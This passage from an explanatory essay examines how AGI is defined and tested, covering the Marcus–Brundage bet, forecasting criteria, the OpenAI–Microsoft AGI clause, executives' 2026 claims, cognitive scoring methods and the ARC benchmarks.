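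| 10 | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Best humans |

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. The list leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

The terms address several problems that the coffee test doesn't. Ten separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, since people also have to study screenplays before they write good ones. A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges must consider whether a task is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, so a system doesn't fail just because no company saw a profit in trying.

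Even so, Marcus and Brundage had to amend the terms. They raised the third task to the standard of *New York Times* obituaries, which seems well beyond an ordinary adult. After Litt expressed concerns about the tenth, they narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must get right. The proofs in these papers can rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or can be reached from them in a limited number of extra pages, which they left "TBA".

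If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. As an ordinary bet, this would be worth taking for Brundage only if his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. But both promised to donate whoever wins, so less is at stake than the odds suggest. Other forecasters were far more doubtful. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows that 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Yet the same page shows a 99% forecast that AI would manage the novel task before 2030, and 90% for the proofs. The forecasters' doubts were probably more about the deadline and the prize-winning books and films.

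The judges have not ruled that any of the ten tasks has been completed, and the deadline is the end of 2027. On the evening of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he wrote this before the autumn's mathematical results.

The tenth task is now the strongest candidate. OpenAI used Astra to turn a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, into a form a computer could check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems also helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A system that can formalise proofs like these can very probably handle ordinary papers. But the criterion is 20 out of 20 on papers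 from different areas, and success on a few famous problems doesn't show that a system can meet it.

The ninth task is harder to judge. The same proofs may well be of Nobel calibre, but VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so the judges would have to decide how much help counts as "little". For the fourth task, Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness is good evidence, but the benchmark covers small puzzle games, not "almost any" video game. The sixth task, read literally, would demand more than most experts can do, because people rarely write 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

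### Forecasting questions and what they date

Metaculus has also asked its forecasters when AGI will arrive, which meant that someone had to define the event. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can do four things:

1. pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that has since stopped running;
2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
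3. reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or talk about the game while playing it.

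Metaculus's question on full AGI has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against interrogators who are trying to expose it and who can send images and audio. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. People who define AGI by mental work alone would consider the robot condition irrelevant, but it could delay the question's resolution by years.

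In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that only the Atari game remained on the weaker list, according to Blockchain News. That seems generous, because a strict judge might also count the third condition as unmet. Developers train language models on so much of the web that few could show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. The Atari condition can also stay unmet simply because nobody has run the test, which Marcus and Brundage's feasibility rule was meant to prevent.

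Forecasts that appear to disagree about when AGI will arrive may be about different events. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. These two forecasts are not about quite the same thing, since matching the best experts is a lower standard than most people mean by superintelligence.

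Later that month the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published. His date and Patel's 2030 are for different events. Patel's is about what AI will be able to do, while full automation normally means that machines do all the work, which also requires companies to adopt the systems and robots to do the physical jobs. A fairer comparison is with Erdil's estimate of about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce a system better than any human expert before 2029. The two still disagree, since Patel expects expert-level AI soon and Erdil considers a similar event unlikely, but by less than the ten years between their dates suggests.

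80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Clean work has clear instructions and an answer someone can check. An example of messy work is running a shop, which involves staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Forecasters can ignore this gap if their criterion for AGI is a set of exams, but not if they are predicting when full automation will arrive.

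### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the arrival of AGI would also have had legal consequences. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts that Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019 and committed another $10 billion in January 2023. Under an unusual condition in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The idea was that something so important should not belong to any one company.

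According to Huxiu, the contract never clearly defined AGI. OpenAI was a party to the contract, yet its own board decided whether AGI had been achieved and could cut off the company's largest partner by declaring that it had. The $100 billion profit figure, added in 2023, gave the two companies a measurable criterion, though it measured commercial success more than intelligence.

In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This dealt with the conflict of interest but did not set a pass mark. Unless the panel had agreed on one beforehand, its members would have had to choose a standard after seeing the system, with a great deal of money depending on their decision.

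The panel never had to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged, but in April they removed the AGI trigger. Huxiu reports that Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. The companies may have had many commercial reasons for the change, but the new terms work better in a contract because no panel of experts is needed to establish that a date has passed.

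### The claims of September 2026

With the clause gone, OpenAI's executives could talk about AGI without contractual consequences, but they disagreed about how close the company was. Huxiu notes that in late August Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he would call AGI. At about the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that OpenAI had covered 80% of the distance. It is hard to know what the 80% measures without a stated end point.

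At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether this was an official declaration, Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

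Brockman had been even vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI's founders had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. Brockman praised Turing for replacing an undefined word with an operational test, but offered no such test for Astra.

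Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's statement as a claim about history and compares it to saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era. This sympathetic reading is probably right, but it means that no test result in 2026 could show that Brockman was wrong.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter, writing on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI on a model it had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Huang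 clearly had one, but that doesn't make his claim false.

More damagingly, Huang had already announced AGI in March. Fortune (2026) reported that when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, Huang answered that AGI had been achieved. If AGI existed in March, it could not have arrived with Astra in September. The two statements are consistent only if Huang changed his standard in between, and in September he did not state one.

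The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but the AGI Society found no definition, test or threshold in either executive's statement. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with which tools. Even if Brockman used it as a definition, the phrase can't serve as a pass mark until someone answers those questions.

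Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may be right, but he did not name any. Because AGI has no stable definition, Johnson does not believe that Astra qualifies, but the lack of a definition is a reason to withhold a verdict in either direction. Goertzel complained after using the model that it lacks a creative spark, but he did not set a pass mark either. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet, even though Astra had just nearly finished the organisation's own benchmark.

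Marcus was in a better position than most critics because he had a list of ten tasks from 2024. On launch day he called Astra impressive, accepted reports that it was a genuine advance, and suggested trying it on the tasks. After Huang's post, Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, something Brockman and Huang had not done. The tests in its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), include the imitation game, the coffee and employment tests, the Levels of AGI, and Marcus and Brundage's tasks.

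There was little to compare for many of these tests. The table gives only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers cannot explain from its design. According to the report, nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities in question. The report lists strong scores in mathematics, computer use and professional work, but these come from newer benchmarks, most of which have no agreed pass mark for AGI.

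OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes proof in the same week. The AGI Society also points out that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised it. Anyone who credits Astra with both achievements is judging two systems as one. A written criterion should name the exact model as well as the test. Otherwise, a company's best result in each field will be credited to a single system that doesn't exist.

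### Who moved the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, and the accusation has some basis in history. Musser describes how, as machines beat people at chess and Go and then learned to chat, the field each time redrew the line between human and machine to keep the two apart. Turing's test is a fair example, since a machine has met the numbers he set and most people have moved on to other tests.

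Forrester makes the charge against Marcus in particular. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The charge is partly right. Six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, but passing takes eight, so a system would also need at least two of the four that only the best humans can do. No single person could plausibly pass. But Marcus published the ten tasks ten months before the definition and 20 months before Astra, so he did not invent a harder test because Astra had done well. The two standards are also compatible, because Marcus and Brundage wrote that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with fewer must lack it.

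Enthusiasts can change the standard too, by lowering it. Musser observes that the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase the distinction that the field once kept redrawing. OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard for AGI, but the company's leaders have also described AGI in terms that set almost no standard to fall short of. In September its president called AGI a spiritual concept, and Information Age reports that Altman had recently dismissed it as an "irrelevant marketing term".

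Changing the standard is sometimes justified. The results with ELIZA and GPT-4o are a good reason to stop using five-minute conversations as a test of intelligence, and would be even if every machine had failed. A fair critic would admit that the machine passed the old test, explain what that test failed to measure, and publish a new one before the next system comes out. A critic who objects only after a machine passes and offers no replacement can fairly be accused of cheating.

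The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that vagueness about AGI matters more as systems get closer to it. A driver going from London to Manchester doesn't need to know exactly where Manchester begins until they reach its suburbs. When the best programs could only play chess, a loose definition did no harm, because no serious definition would have counted them as AGI. For a system like Quill, the choice between a pass mark of 90% and one of 95% can decide whether it counts as AGI.

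## Comparing mental abilities with people's

A cognitive definition requires comparing a system with people across the whole range of mental abilities, and there are two main methods. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten abilities and add up the scores. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose finding where a system ranks among a sample of people on each of ten abilities, without combining the results.

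### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's observation in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Later psychologists gave many tests to many people and grouped the tests whose scores were closely correlated. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed these studies and arranged the abilities in three layers, with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and below those are dozens of narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples. Almost all the major IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme to some degree.

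Hendrycks and colleagues turned the theory into a score for AI by choosing ten broad components and giving each one 10% of the marks. They split each component into narrower abilities and divided its marks among them. Reasoning, for example, has 2% for deduction, 4% for induction, 2% for understanding what other people know, 1% for planning and 1% for adapting to unstated rules. A grader tests the system on tasks for each ability and adds up the marks to get the AGI Score. A system needs 100% to count as AGI.

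| Component | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
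| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
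| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Because the weights are equal, this is also the average of its ten percentage scores (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30).

The paper specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. It also advises graders to reword questions in case a developer has trained the system on them. But with this approach, two graders may give the same system different scores.

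GPT-5 lost ten of its 43 missing points on memory storage. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that many of the others came from tasks with pictures or sound. Khoja is also an author of the paper that scored GPT-5. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. It also lost points for inventing facts. Without web access, it made up answers to more than 30% of the very specific questions on one quiz.

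### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

An average allows a system's strengths to make up for its gaps. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then appear general while failing completely at something essential. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentages together and takes the tenth root:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

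The zero for memory storage wipes out everything else. Without that component, the geometric mean of the other nine is about 58%.

Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, not zero, partly because the formula replaces any zero with a tiny positive number. The 16% depends mostly on that number. If the formula replaced zero with 1%, GPT-5 would get about 39%. Fourati also used an earlier version of the scores, which totalled 58%.

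Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over a range of formulas, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, in which low scores count even more heavily than in the geometric mean. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati argues that 24% fits GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on the second ARC benchmark better than 58% does. This is weak support, because percentages on different scales can easily be close by chance.

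Whether a strength should offset a gap depends on whether the work needs both abilities. A translator who forgot every client overnight could still translate well, but a personal assistant who did so could not do the job. The geometric mean is too harsh as a general rule, because it would give the deaf mathematician from the earlier example zero overall if she scored zero for hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the average is too lenient. They warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

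The choice of formula affects claims about progress, such as Khoja and Hiscott's claim that GPT-5 was roughly halfway to AGI. If a new version of GPT-5 scored 30% on memory storage and was otherwise the same, its average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. The choice does not affect which systems reach 100%, because all of the formulas require full marks on every component.

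It is also unclear whether a single total means as much for machines as for people. A total is a useful summary of a person because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. This does not mean that models have more general intelligence than people, because newer models tend to be better at everything, which by itself makes scores rise together, and most models learn from much the same text.

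On a similar set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence. But if the trend is real, a total score summarizes the newest models less well than it did older ones.

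### Estimates for newer systems

GPT-5's score of 57% is out of date, and measured scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Without running the tests, Todd judged in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, would beat 57% in a good harness, especially on memory, but very probably would not reach 100%.

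A rough upper limit is 90%, which a system would score if it recovered every point GPT-5 lost except those for memory storage. Newer systems have probably recovered some of those points. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which tests whether a system can work out a hidden sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong". ARC-AGI-3 also requires working out hidden rules, and GPT-6 Astra has almost finished that benchmark in one harness. But this isn't evidence of progress on unrelated abilities, such as keeping a musical beat. The best systems of late 2026 seem likely to score between 57% and 90%, though this is a guess from partial evidence.

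The last ten points depend largely on what counts as memory. A system that searches its saved notes could probably summarise yesterday's story. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strong ability to hide a weak one. Their idea of memory is closer to a module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience. A grader who accepted notes could give the same system several more points than one who did not.

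Khoja has forecast a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. A 95% pass mark is less strict than it sounds, because a system could nearly reach it with only half the marks for memory storage.

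Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates models on an index of general capability. GPT-4 has a rating of 126, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has 162. The index compares models with one another, so these ratings are not IQ scores, and a rating of 162 is no evidence that a model matches an educated adult.

### DeepMind's percentile profile

Burnell and colleagues think earlier methods, including the AGI Score, lack robust comparisons with people. They list ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, restraint and switching between strategies). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

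The method has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** It attempts several private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. The tasks vary in difficulty and format so that one quirk, such as a multiple-choice layout, does not decide the result.
2. **Test people.** A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
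3. **Build the profile.** For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

If Quill, the bookkeeping system from the earlier example, scores 72 out of 100 on the attention tasks and only 200 of 1,000 adults score lower, Quill is at the 20th percentile. On a much harder set of reasoning tasks, a score of 40 might put it at the 95th. Testers would also repeat the tasks, because a language model can give very different answers to the same question.

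In the profile, a strength in one faculty does not make up for a gap in another. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

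The two methods can give different results for the same system. Burnell and colleagues test how well the whole system keeps track of information over time, by whatever means, so Quill's saved notes would count. Quill might therefore score above the median for memory on DeepMind's profile but zero for memory storage on the AGI Score. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and the network.

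The profiles in DeepMind's paper belong to hypothetical systems, so they offer no result to set beside GPT-5's 57%.

### Whether human tests work on machines

A test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. One example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known IQ test in which the test-taker chooses the shape that completes a visual pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when they were shown the pictures. When the same puzzles were described in text, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models' low scores on the pictures seem to have come mostly from poor vision, whereas a person's low score usually points to weak reasoning, because almost everyone who takes the test can see the shapes clearly.

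A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Test-takers with equal ability should then have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers cannot treat a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's until they have checked for measurement invariance between people and models.

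Questionnaire answers show a problem with comparing language models with people. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in language models, describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but models that agreed with one tended to agree with both. Response bias, the habit of answering in a certain way whatever the statement, explained 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

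If a model tends to agree with whatever statement it is given, that seriously undermines personality tests of AI. It affects ability tests much less, because agreeing with a calculus problem doesn't solve it.

Some evidence from questionnaires is also more encouraging. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) compared older and newer GPT and LLaMA models and found that the newer model in each family gave answers that fitted the expected structure better. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve, although all of these models are now old. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that human questionnaires often lose their structure when models answer them, but suggests that researchers may need to redesign the test rather than give up on the trait it was meant to measure. Strict invariance is a demanding standard even for people. *GYROval* cites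 an analysis in which an index of human values failed it across countries.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their use of human tests by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They test narrow abilities separately so that strength in one can't easily mask weakness in another, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues say they want to measure what a system can do, not how it does it. They accept that some parts of human thinking may not matter for machines, and they list poorly targeted tests as a source of uncertainty.

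Varied tasks work well against problems like the one with Raven's matrices, because researchers can see where the trouble lies when a system does well with text and badly with pictures. But varied tasks do not show that a high score predicts anything useful. Psychologists have that evidence for people, since *g* strongly predicts performance at work and in education. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to an AI system's work in practice.

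### Weights and expertise

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, so hearing counts as much as reasoning. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory does not require this, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 90% if a judge counted only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 30% if the judge counted only vision and the three kinds of memory. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists did not develop the theory to judge AI, and that people who adapt the tests and set the weights are making new choices, which they should disclose.

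Neither method tests whether an AI can give expert help, which is a more serious limitation for anyone seeking it. A person could get full marks for general knowledge and mathematics without being able to set a broken wrist or draft a will. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised job skills and do not claim that the score predicts which jobs AI can do. They say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a degree but is not equivalent to a professional qualification.

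DeepMind's percentiles have the same limitation, even at the top. Suppose five of every 1,000 people in the sample are doctors. A system at the 99th percentile for medical knowledge outperforms 990 of those 1,000 people, but the ten it does not outperform could include all five doctors. A hospital would need to compare the system with a sample of only doctors.

### Tests for the missing abilities

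Burnell and colleagues could not complete their own profile because they found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026 they announced a competition with Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions.

The competition has produced at least some working tests. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes entering one for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of eight variants of two simple games that won a prize in the same category. In one game, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and a good player may have to abandon the original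 plan. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days of one game on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and it kept building even after writing that this had been "a critical mistake".

In the other game, the player has three creatures and must learn by trial and error which does best against each opponent. Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, found a good match on its third turn but used many more turns rechecking the bad ones. By the time it settled on a plan, the game had reversed which creatures were strong, and the model did not explore again.

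zxsimon and a partner also entered a test of metacognition, which did not win. One of zxsimon's ideas for this faculty was to have a model bet on its answers instead of just stating its confidence. For example, it might gain one point for a right answer, lose three for a wrong one, and get nothing for declining to answer. A player who wants the most points should answer only when more than 75% sure. A model that claims to be unsure but keeps answering is either misreporting its confidence or failing to act on it.

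Turn Bench is still far from what Burnell and colleagues asked for. It had only five human testers, who all found the games easy but were too few to be a representative sample of adults. Anyone can play the games online, so future models may train on them. zxsimon also doubts that a good score would carry over to practical work, because the games do not closely resemble any real job and nobody has shown that the results hold when the wording of the instructions changes.

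## Testing how a system learns something unfamiliar

A profile of mental abilities shows what a system can do, but little about how it acquired those abilities. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task that stays the same. A chess engine beats every human player, but if the rules changed so that pawns could also move sideways, a club player would adjust within a few games, while programmers would have to modify the engine. Researchers who define intelligence by learning therefore want to test a system on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

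### Two formulas for intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a measure they called universal intelligence. It scores an agent by how well it would do across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
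- μ is an environment, meaning anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

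The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If one environment needs a 3-bit program and another a 10-bit program, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second gets 0.1 from the first and only about 0.0005 from the second. (Real programs are much longer, but the tilt towards simplicity is the same.)

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. The formula also doesn't account for where an agent's ability came from. If a designer gave an agent good strategies for the simplest billion environments, it would only have to recognise which one it was in, and it could outscore an agent that worked everything out for itself.

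François Chollet's alternative, from the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, charges a system for what it already knew and for the practice it needed. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is the level the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system saw while learning. Prior knowledge is the relevant information built into the system at the start, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. The full formula also weights the tasks and allows for different courses of training.

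Two programs might reach the same skill at an unfamiliar card game after starting with 1 unit of prior knowledge each, but one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 99. The denominator adds prior knowledge and experience, giving 2 for the first program and 100 for the second, so the first counts as 50 times as intelligent on this task. Chollet's quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so this measure can't be calculated exactly either. A tester can approximate it by making every task new and requiring only knowledge that everyone has.

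### How training data can buy a learning test

Chollet tried to test this kind of learning with the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge needed is what small children know about objects, shapes and counting.

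GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a post by Chollet that Willison (2024) quoted. Then OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model had. ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same type, came out in March 2025. o3 scored 3% on it at its medium setting, while ordinary people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

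That gap has closed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition, where programs must run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

Some of this progress may come from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. Every ARC-AGI-1 and 2 puzzle has a different rule, and the official test puzzles are private, so a model cannot simply memorise the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's launch paper for its third benchmark, describes how developers can still train for the test. A developer has a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles are no longer very unfamiliar. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model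 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC data, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from that data.

At the other extreme, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random numbers and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It scores far lower than o3 but might rank higher on Chollet's measure, because o3 had trained on a large share of the internet and on the public ARC puzzles.

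### ARC-AGI-3

The third benchmark replaces static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five unexplained keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, such as a picture of a door key. They are turn-based, so quick reflexes do not help.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later ones combine it with new ideas. The designers rejected levels that random button-pressing could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed the first level to be easier to solve by chance. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and designed to differ from the public ones, so that training on the public games gives less of an advantage.

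ARC Prize tested its roughly 500 human players at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

A system's score on a level is the human baseline (the median number of actions among people who finished it) divided by the system's number of actions, then squared. If the median person needs 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 4%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, later levels count for more than early ones, and an unfinished level scores zero. The squaring, along with the zeros for unfinished levels, helps explain why OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at only 48% on games that people can solve. Someone who finishes a level with 40% more actions than the baseline gets about 51% for it.

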